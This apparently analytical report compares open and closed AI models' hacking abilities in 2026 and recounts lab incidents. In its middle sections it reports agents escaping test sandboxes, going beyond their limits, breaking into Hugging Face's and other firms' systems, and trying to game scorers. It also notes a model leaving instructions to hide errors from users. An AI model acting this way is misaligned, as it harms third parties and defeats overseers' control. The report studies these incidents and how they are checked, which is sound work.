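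If the lag is four to seven months, an open model would match Mythos Preview between 7 August and 7 November. AISI didn't make this prediction, and wrote that its results could not show whether open models would repeat a jump that large. Experts were doubtful too. In SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*, published in July, Drew Dennison of the security company Semgrep said that Mythos stood out for building exploits (working attacks that take advantage of a security hole), and that "nothing open-weight is close to that".

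Kimi K3 came too early and wasn't good enough. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 took over the network in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, about the level of Opus 4.6, which was five months older. In 41 attempts to exploit holes in Google's Chrome browser, K3 never ran its own code on the target, whereas the best American models did so about 20 times.

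GLM-5.3 is a much better candidate. Z.ai published its weights on 25 August, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*, 140 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview. Anthropic tested both models on the same Chrome vulnerabilities. Kumari reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On a harder internal test, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of tasks and Mythos on 6%, while K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored zero, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. In another experiment, GLM-5.3 worked for about a day, with less than an hour of a researcher's attention, and found several unknown vulnerabilities in a browser. It combined them into an attack that could read files on the computer of anyone who opened a malicious web page.

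In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote for Anthropic that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Mythos Preview appeared in April, four months before GLM-5.3's release. Anthropic has an interest in making open models look dangerous, though it gains little commercially from announcing that a rival has caught up. Anthropic's findings broadly agree with CAISI's.

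Epoch's estimate of six to seven months is harder to reconcile with a match, because counting back from August puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of January or February, before Mythos. Results from the security company Irregular also suggest a longer lag. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but Irregular had first seen similar progress in closed models with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.

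Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 sometimes remembered the code it was supposed to examine. In a separate test, the model had to find holes that the testers had planted in open-source programs, and remembered code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular reviewed. Closed models also remember code, so this doesn't necessarily distort their comparison with GLM-5.3, but both may be worse at finding holes in unfamiliar software than in the software used to test them.

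So an open model matched Mythos Preview at building browser exploits early in the predicted period. It is less clear whether one has matched it at taking over a network. The browser exploit result supports the estimate only modestly, because the predicted period was three months long and Chinese companies were publishing a strong new model about once a month that summer.

The closed models had also improved by August. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports Z.ai's own comparison with Mythos 5, a later model. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on the Chrome test and Mythos 5 scored 78%. These scores give credit for partial progress, so they are much higher than Anthropic's counts of complete exploits. But a newer closed model's ability to find harder vulnerabilities doesn't make a company safer if its software still has an old one.

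### Distillation and theft

Chinese developers catch up partly through their own research, but they may also distil closed models, which means training their own models on the closed models' answers. This gives them worked examples that they would otherwise have to pay experts to write or find by trial and error, though it doesn't give them the closed model's weights. Distillation takes a great many questions, which the closed model's owner can see, so a developer that wants to hide it has a reason to spread the questions over many accounts. In February 2026 Anthropic alleged that rivals had used about 24,000 fake accounts to distil Claude.

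The number of accounts is weak evidence of how much the rivals' models improved. The dates are more informative for K3, which the White House accused Moonshot of distilling from Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 launched in June, went offline three days later and wasn't cleared to return until about the start of July. Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July, so it could have used Fable for roughly three weeks at most. That might be enough for some late fine-tuning, but it can hardly explain most of what K3 can do. Moonshot could still have distilled earlier Claude models.

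Researchers at the software company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai didn't respond to a request for comment, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). GPT-5.5 came out in April and GLM-5.2 on 16 June, so the delay was short here too.

Distillation works only on models that the copier can use. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small group of partners, and Z.ai presumably couldn't send it millions of questions. If GLM-5.3 matches it, Z.ai must have used other means, such as its own training or the outputs of weaker closed models. A crackdown on distillation might therefore lengthen the lag by less than Anthropic hopes. It would probably work better against companies with few researchers of their own.

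Thieves who copied the weights wouldn't have to wait at all. The *International AI Safety Report* reported no confirmed public case as of December 2025, but a government that stole the weights of a model like Mythos would have good reason to keep the theft secret. It could use the model without safeguards while its targets believed that only trusted defenders had anything as strong. In this respect theft is worse for defenders than publication, because when a company publishes a model, defenders know about it and can use it themselves. The theft also wouldn't show up in the lag estimates, which count only models that evaluators can download.

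### What defenders do with the head start

Anthropic gave early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, which covered the launch partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. According to thezvi's *Claude Mythos #2*, Anthropic promised them $100 million in free use, donated another $4 million in cash and committed to reporting on progress after 90 days. Fasano and colleagues write that the participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

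Open-source projects often publish the fix for a security hole before they send the update to users. An attacker can read the fix, work out what was wrong and attack everyone who is still waiting for the update. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped into working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. The victim had to click only once. A programme that finds thousands of holes leads to thousands of fixes for attackers to study, so software makers have to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

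The staged release of GLM-5.3 gave Z.ai's security partners a head start too, but only of about two weeks. According to eWeek, Z.ai also published a ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities it had identified in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel. If defenders need months to fix the vulnerabilities they find, two weeks helps a little, mostly by letting them learn which ones to worry about.

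People outside these programmes still benefit when a partner fixes software they use, such as a web browser. But nobody in Glasswing is likely to examine the appointment system that a hospital commissioned for itself. Such systems often have simple flaws, for example letting a patient see another patient's records by changing a number in the web address. When Semgrep tested models on flaws of this kind in June, GLM-5.2 did slightly better than Anthropic's coding tool and found them for about 17 cents each, an eighth of what the leading closed models cost, according to SC Media.

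Even small open models can help. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that the security company Aisle showed code from Anthropic's public examples to a range of models. All eight models tested on a hole in the FreeBSD operating system found it, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens. The models were less reliable on a hole in OpenBSD, a related system. One of OpenAI's open models worked out the whole attack and essentially proposed the real fix, while a model from Alibaba labeled the code safe.

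But Aisle had given the models the relevant code, and finding it among millions of lines is a large part of the work. Defenders without Mythos could presumably do some of what Glasswing's partners did, but they would have to narrow the search themselves. Dennison found that the software around a model, which picks out the code worth checking, mattered more in Semgrep's tests than the choice of model.

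### Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. Claude's safeguards blocked the forensic work, so the investigators switched to GLM-5.2, an open model that had been public for about a month and rarely refuses cyber tasks. Investigators using an open model don't have to prove who they are during an attack. They can also work entirely on their own machines, which is useful because the evidence may contain passwords and customers' data.

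Supporters of open weights have emphasized this episode, which is a good example of a drawback of closure that refusal tests don't measure. But the same lack of refusals that helped Hugging Face would also have helped anyone who wanted to attack it next. One case can't settle whether open models help defenders more than attackers. We would need to know how many investigations they save and how many break-ins they make possible, and nobody has counted either.

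Hugging Face got what it needed from a model four to seven months behind the frontier, so the case does not show that developers should publish the weights of frontier models such as Mythos. A policy of holding back only the most capable models for half a year would have left GLM-5.2 available. Anthropic could reduce the problem further by approving large potential targets, such as Hugging Face, before they are attacked.

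GLM-5.3 is a harder test of whether attackers gain more. By 6 October, six weeks after Z.ai published the weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed this out, and Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that he thinks it weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence against the most alarming forecasts, but six weeks is short, and investigators usually can't tell which model an attacker ran on a private machine. The model also needs a lot of computing power, so most amateurs who can't rent that power can't run it. Attackers were already using other open tools. Axios reported that in August, before the weights came out, researchers at the company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

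## Accidents inside closed laboratories

Companies keep models closed partly to keep dangerous ones under their control. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. A model that OpenAI had never released or meant to release carried out most of the break-in while taking a routine test on OpenAI's own machines. Nobody had stolen the model's weights or jailbroken it. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that Claude models had also broken into other organisations' systems.

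### OpenAI's test environment

OpenAI measures how well a model can hack before releasing it, so that it knows which safeguards to add. One of its tests, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a security hole. The agent has to turn that hole into a working attack and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI switches off the filters that would block this work for customers so that it can measure the model's full ability.

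With the filters off, safety depended on isolation. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a closed-off environment with no direct internet connection. The agents still needed ordinary software packages, which they could fetch from a shared internal server. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes how they used that server to get out of their sandboxes.

The problem began in training, two months before the attack. On 8 May an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using online documents that it couldn't open. It tried and failed to reach the internet through the package server, but left a file on the server. Four days later another agent, missing a file for its own task, left a note on the server asking other agents to upload that file. More agents found the notes and added their own, turning the server into a message board that OpenAI had not planned. By 26 May agents had reached the internet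 through the server. Around that time, an internal team noticed both the message board and the forbidden access.

On 26 June agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator rights on the server. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day. The staff on call traced the alarm to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using the server as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network, but advised that there was no need to stop the run. The run continued for another week, until the agents' traffic crashed the server. OpenAI then found the administrator account the agents had created. It rebuilt the server, closed the security holes it knew about and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know how much the agents were communicating.

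### The attack

Agents were back on the internet on 8 July and had a new message board the same day. On 10 July one of them found access keys belonging to 14 Hugging Face users, which someone had left exposed in a public dataset, and posted them on the board. The next morning an agent uploaded a malicious dataset that made Hugging Face's servers reveal some of their passwords. That afternoon agents began running commands on one of the servers, and in under 13 hours they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

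They also stored stolen data in a user's account at another company, which OpenAI doesn't name, and took over an application that a customer was running on the cloud provider Modal.

OpenAI invited two employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, to investigate the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board by 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on the unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use.

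OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. METR found a slightly different motive. Many agents had already concluded that their task was impossible, and mostly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They had worked out how to calculate the flags before the attack started, but didn't submit them because they expected the scorer to check their records and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so they could have passed the test without attacking Hugging Face.

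The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One agent refused to join what it called malicious activity, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because that would be social engineering. But METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one.

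OpenAI's training had encouraged some of this behavior by rewarding the research model for being persistent and working with other agents. In one training task, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, but the site had no setting for this. The agent discovered that its browser had full control of the machine, used that control to change the time and received a reward. OpenAI later found that this kind of probing had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model.

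METR's account has some weaknesses. The investigators had six days and a huge amount of text, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They could not rule out that it misled them. At least 7% of the transcripts contained entries the agents faked, though the ones METR found were small experiments. METR did not examine OpenAI's safeguards or its response, so what we know about those comes from OpenAI.

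### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face noticed the attack first and had cut off the agents' access by 13 July. It announced the break-in on 16 July and reported it to the police without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 events and could tell that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but not which model powered it.

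OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Two days later, an alarm flagged strange activity on OpenAI's internal network. Agents running on another unreleased model had used keys and code left over from the earlier break-in to become administrators again. While investigating, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face passwords in the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. OpenAI told the public the next day.

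According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's technical report describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says, more gently, that with hindsight some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It has since introduced software that reads the models' reasoning and alerts staff, and it says this monitoring would have called in the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI designed the monitoring after it knew what to look for, and a future accident may look different.

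### Anthropic's four cases

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own cyber test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic ran the tests with Irregular, the security company that also tested GLM-5.3. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Unlike OpenAI's agents, Claude didn't have to break out of its test environment.

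Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real website. In four runs it attacked the real company instead, and it reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In every run it eventually recognised that the system was real but carried on.

Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to the public registry where programmers get Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used the company's passwords to get further into its systems. Early in the run, Mythos 5 had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it had then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation.

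An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic regards these cases as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. The open connection supports this view, because a model told that everything is simulated has some excuse for attacking what it finds. Opus 4.7 has much less excuse, because it kept going after it recognised a real system. Anthropic says that Mythos 5's conduct also fell short, and SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that the model's recklessness worries the company most. The newest of the three models behaved best, but Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from three incidents that weren't a controlled comparison.

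On 9 September Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outside system in January. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the AI agents Anthropic used for its first search missed this case. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others.

The delays before the public heard about these incidents varied a lot:

| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed it | Who told the public, and when | Delay |
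|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents set up a program on Hugging Face with other people's access keys | 26 May | OpenAI | OpenAI, by 26 August | Up to 3 months |
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI identified its models on 21 July | 3 days, and 8 days for the cause |
| Claude models broke into three organisations | From April | Anthropic, in July | Anthropic, on 30 July | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
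| Claude Opus 4.6 broke into another system | January | Anthropic, in August | Anthropic, on 9 September | More than 7 months |

The delay was shortest in the case where the victim noticed. Anthropic reached two of its first three victims before it published, and neither had detected anything. If Anthropic had not looked, or had kept quiet about what it found, the public would probably never have heard of these cases.

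### What secret weights can't prevent

Keeping a model's weights secret does not limit what the model can do when its developer runs it. A model only produces text, and it can break into a server only if other software turns that text into commands and a network carries them there. OpenAI's agents had both, so they could attack Hugging Face even though their weights stayed in OpenAI's data centres.

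These cases are therefore evidence that a closed model isn't necessarily contained, but they don't show that OpenAI should have published the research model. Outsiders with the weights might have noticed the model probing its surroundings, but the best early evidence was in OpenAI's training records and server logs, which companies don't normally publish with the weights. Publication would also have let anyone connect an unusually persistent hacking model to the internet on purpose.

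The cases also don't show that developers of open models have fewer accidents. Moonshot and Z.ai also test agents with tools, and they have to do it before they publish the weights, so they face the same problem as closed laboratories. They may have had no such incidents, or they may have missed them, as Anthropic did for months, or decided not to announce them. Hugging Face couldn't tell which model had attacked it until OpenAI matched the passwords, and an incident with a private copy of an open model would be even harder to trace.

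The number of known incidents therefore depends on how hard companies look, what they choose to disclose and how many tests they run. The first three Anthropic incidents came from six runs out of 141,006, or about one run in 23,500. A company that ran a tenth as many tests under the same conditions would probably find one bad run or none. The rate is uncertain because the search that produced it missed the January case. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler similarly warned in July that two companies' disclosures in nine days did not establish a pattern across the industry.

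### Stopping a model after an accident

Defenders of closed models can reasonably reply that accidents will happen, and that what matters is whether someone can stop the model afterwards. OpenAI was able to do so. On 20 July it blocked all runs of ExploitGym and cut its research machines off from most of the internet. By 23 July it had locked down the weights of the research model and closely related models, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model and of others derived from it. It then moved the weights into restricted storage and removed the copies from their original locations. A closed developer can also decide not to release a model after a bad test.

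Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It also paused some training and tightened its security, according to the machine-written summary in OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026).

Nobody could withdraw downloaded copies of GLM-5.3, even if the model turned out to have the same tendency to break out of its environment. Being able to withdraw a closed model is therefore a serious advantage in accidents as well as in misuse.

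OpenAI's measures could prevent a repeat, but they came too late to limit the damage to Hugging Face. The attack had been over for a week when OpenAI connected it to its own models. Many of the agents had stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons METR couldn't determine, and Hugging Face shut out the rest. It took OpenAI until 29 July, nine days after it understood what had happened, to find and shut down another version from the same model family that was still in use.

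Critics can answer that a company's power to stop a model is of little use if competition discourages the company from using it, since a pause delays the next product while rivals carry on. OpenAI let the run continue after the alarm on 27 June, and it restarted cyber tests two days after discovering that agents had taken over a server. These decisions look hasty, but OpenAI doesn't mention commercial pressure in its account, and the staff's failure to understand what they were seeing would explain the decisions at least as well. OpenAI says the behaviour didn't fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that the people who saw the message board and the people in charge of the response didn't have the same information. It was also easier for Anthropic to stop immediately in late July, because by then everyone knew what such agents could do.

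OpenAI has since changed its rules, which should help with either cause. In June, the staff on call could let a run continue even though they knew agents were misusing the server. Now, if staff receive a severe alert about a model and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. But OpenAI can relax this rule if the alarms slow its research too much.

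### Tools, permissions and containment

GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack on Hugging Face while customers were using the same model for ordinary work. The agents in the test had no filters, reduced safeguards and permission to reason for unusually long. After the attack, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to break into the systems around it during ExploitGym. With the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products, the rate could be less than a hundredth of the rate with the simpler set-up used for research models. These were OpenAI's own preliminary experiments, but even a much smaller effect would mean that the same weights can be fairly safe in one deployment and dangerous in another.

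Anthropic similarly says that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what Claude did in the tests. So these closed models posed the greatest risk to outsiders whose systems a version without those safeguards could reach, rather than to customers, who used a version with them.

The same is true of open models. A hospital that runs GLM-5.3 offline and lets it read only the documents it needs is at less risk from an accident than OpenAI was in July, while a start-up that gives the same model its administrator passwords and connects it to everything is at more risk. OpenAI's main advice to other organisations is to have several independent barriers, so that an agent that gets through one still can't reach anything important. Any operator can follow this advice, whether it rents a model or downloads it.

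Customers of a closed model also connect it to their own tools and sometimes give it too much power, but the company selling access can watch for dangerous commands and refuse to continue. OpenAI offers customers a mode in which a second model reviews risky actions before they happen, and found that this mode would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the Hugging Face runs it tested. People who run downloaded models have to install similar checks themselves. Many of them will build their own sandboxes, and some will be worse than OpenAI's.

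OpenAI also expects criminals to build groups of attacking agents deliberately. Better sandboxes help a great deal against accidents, but not against these criminals, who don't want their agents contained. The July attack suggests that a laboratory needs better sandboxes most before release, when it tests its strongest models with the safeguards off.

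## What outsiders can check

OpenAI and Anthropic both say they have made their testing safer since July. Outsiders can't easily confirm this, because the test environments, the logs and some of the models stay inside the companies. How a developer releases a model largely determines what outsiders can find out.

| | Open-weight model | Closed model on public sale | Closed model used only internally |
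|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Anyone with the hardware can test it, and repeat the test years later on the same copy | Customers can test it together with its filters, until the company changes or withdraws it | Only evaluators whom the company invites can test it |
| Internal mechanisms | Anyone with the hardware can record and change what happens inside the model | Only the company and invited evaluators can do this | Only the company and invited evaluators can do this |
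| Training data | Outsiders see what the developer publishes | Outsiders see what the developer publishes | Outsiders usually see nothing |
| Safeguards | Anyone can test the refusals; filters and monitoring differ between operators | Customers can test refusals and filters, but can't see how well the company monitors use | Outsiders rely on the company's description or on invited evaluators |
| Incidents | Victims may notice an attack, but nobody has a record of all copies | The company has logs, and victims may notice | The company has logs, and victims may notice if the model gets out |

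Open weights help outsiders least in checking training data. Researchers can sometimes infer what a model was trained on, as Irregular did when GLM-5.3 recalled code it was supposed to examine. But this reveals only fragments of the data, and it works on closed models too.

### Safety research on open and closed models

Some safety research requires a model's weights, which customers of closed services don't have. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) compared the internal activity of 13 open models as they processed harmful and harmless requests. The average difference between the two was a pattern that seemed to control refusals. Erasing this pattern made the models answer most harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The paper explains why people can remove refusals so cheaply, but it also gave them a method for doing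 so.

Casper and colleagues say the release of DeepSeek R1 made independent safety research possible on a model close to the frontier. They cite work by Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of models, which found patterns inside R1 that became active when the model backtracked in its reasoning. Anyone can download the same weights and check the result.

Closed developers also publish safety research, but others can usually repeat only part of it. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes a study with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. "Scheming" means pretending to follow the developer's aims while secretly pursuing others. The researchers measured it by counting "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task, and found them in models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.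 OpenAI then trained versions of its o3 and o4-mini models to reason about a set of rules against scheming before acting. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

Any customer with the right test environments could have checked the 13% figure, because o3 was on sale. Only OpenAI and Apollo could check the 0.4% figure, which came from a version OpenAI had trained for the study. Other researchers could try the same training on an open model, but they would learn only whether the method works in general, not whether OpenAI's figure is right. OpenAI warned that the models had become better at recognising tests, which might explain some of the improvement.

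Findings from a model's training are even harder to check. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol, while in training, began leaving instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. An outsider could hardly have discovered this by testing the finished model. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing it, since probably nobody would have known otherwise.

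Companies can also check each other. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's models and published the results. A competitor has little reason to overlook flaws, but the tests covered only models that had already been released.

### What developers publish about their models

A developer can publish a model's weights without explaining how it trained or tested the model. When DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025, its system card (the document that describes a model and its tests) didn't mention any pre-release safety tests. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* pointed out that the company might have run such tests without publishing the results, but outsiders had no way to know. They could test the weights themselves only after the release. Transformer thought V3.2 probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous.

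The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, measures how much developers disclose. The researchers check 100 indicators, such as whether a company says where its training data came from, and give a point for each one it satisfies. In the December 2025 edition (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*), 13 companies averaged 40 points, down from 58 in 2024. They disclosed least about training data, computing power and what happens once people use their models.

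IBM, which publishes the weights of its Granite models, came first with 95 points. But three other companies known for open models, DeepSeek (32), Meta (31) and Alibaba (26), scored lower than Anthropic (46), Google (41) and OpenAI (35). xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each. So whether a company published weights was a poor predictor of how much else it disclosed.

The fall in the average overstates how much more secretive companies became, because the researchers also changed some indicators and scored DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI for the first time. The index measures disclosure, not safety, so a company could score well by describing poor safeguards in detail.

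### Tests before release

Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside organisations test early versions of its models. Their tests of GPT-5 included its hacking ability, its tendency to deceive and its help with planning laboratory work. The company decides whom to invite. It also has voluntary agreements with CAISI and AISI, which are taxpayer-funded government institutes.

These tests can find real problems. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two previously unknown security holes in ChatGPT Agent, which uses websites on a customer's behalf. CAISI first thought other protections would stop attackers from exploiting the holes, but when it combined them with a trick that hijacks the agent, the attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the customer on any site where they had logged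 in.

Bengio and colleagues warn that pre-release tests have become less reliable because models more often recognise a test and exploit loopholes in it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, who test models that are already public, have a similar problem. They found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities needed for AI research are getting harder to measure.

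Another weakness is that evaluators have often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. These tests also miss much about how a company manages the model, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use.

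### Reviews and investigations by invitation

An evaluator can also review a company's own safety report. When METR did this for Anthropic in 2025, it received unredacted internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers what Anthropic had written about AI speeding up AI research. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR could publish this disagreement, which suggests that the review was more than a formality.

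The public has to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, METR spent 11 weeks studying how fast Anthropic was improving its models, and estimated that their scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could list what was missing and state whether its conclusions depended on it.

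ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could also help other companies go faster, which would increase the risk. Both reasons may well be sincere, but an outsider can't tell which one justified a given redaction because Anthropic removed the evidence needed to judge.

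Companies also choose whether to let anyone investigate an accident. Geo News (2026) reports that OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research six days at its offices after the attack on Hugging Face. That is far less than the 11 weeks METR spent on its study at Anthropic. METR has since begun to investigate Anthropic's incidents too, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. It wants investigators to read transcripts, interview employees and study how the model's training might have encouraged its behaviour.

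### The promise of embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Amodei promised that outside evaluators would work inside Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised "employee-like access". By late November both companies had announced their first evaluators.

| Company | Evaluator | What it examines | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | Its findings, without Anthropic's approval but subject to narrow redactions |
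| Anthropic | SecureBio | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report | What Anthropic approves |
| Anthropic | Faculty, part of Accenture | Model behaviour and resistance to attack | Less than METR, under terms still at an early stage |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Two reports, after redactions |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the monitoring of models | Its findings, after redactions |
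| OpenAI | Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Its findings, after redactions |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Some findings, though it works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Anthropic has largely kept its promise with METR. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. If Anthropic redacts something, METR can object publicly without revealing what it was. The November study of Anthropic's speed came from an earlier arrangement, so it doesn't show how well the new one works.

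OpenAI gives its evaluators valuable access, but less than Altman promised. METR can test versions of a model from different stages of training and choose its own priorities within the agreed run. Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, but OpenAI decides in advance which employees Apollo may talk to. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to more people.

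Apollo's terms also bar it from publishing what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, according to Apollo's announcement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to explain its limits essential. The right is useful because readers learn where the evidence stops, but a company could refuse so often that they learn little else.

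It also matters who pays the evaluators. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, but expected non-profit evaluators to use their own money in pilots. METR can probably afford this, since it raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. But it still depends on companies for access, and those companies can invite a different evaluator next time.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company and don't depend on it financially. Accenture may meet this test because it is so large. But it already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, and evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. OpenAI has a similar problem with Goodfire, which it reportedly considered buying for more than $5 billion. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like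 contract work. Goodfire turned the sale down, which suggests it values its independence.

### What the law requires

Companies can withdraw voluntary access, so legal duties matter even where they require less. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report that summarises their risk assessments and describes the role of outside evaluators. They may redact trade secrets. They must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The public will see only anonymous summaries of these incidents, starting in 2027.

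The Act defines these incidents narrowly. Losing control of a model counts if someone dies or is injured. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI's duty to report it would probably depend on whether the agents had deceived the company in this way.

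A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents that it would not give an evaluator. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

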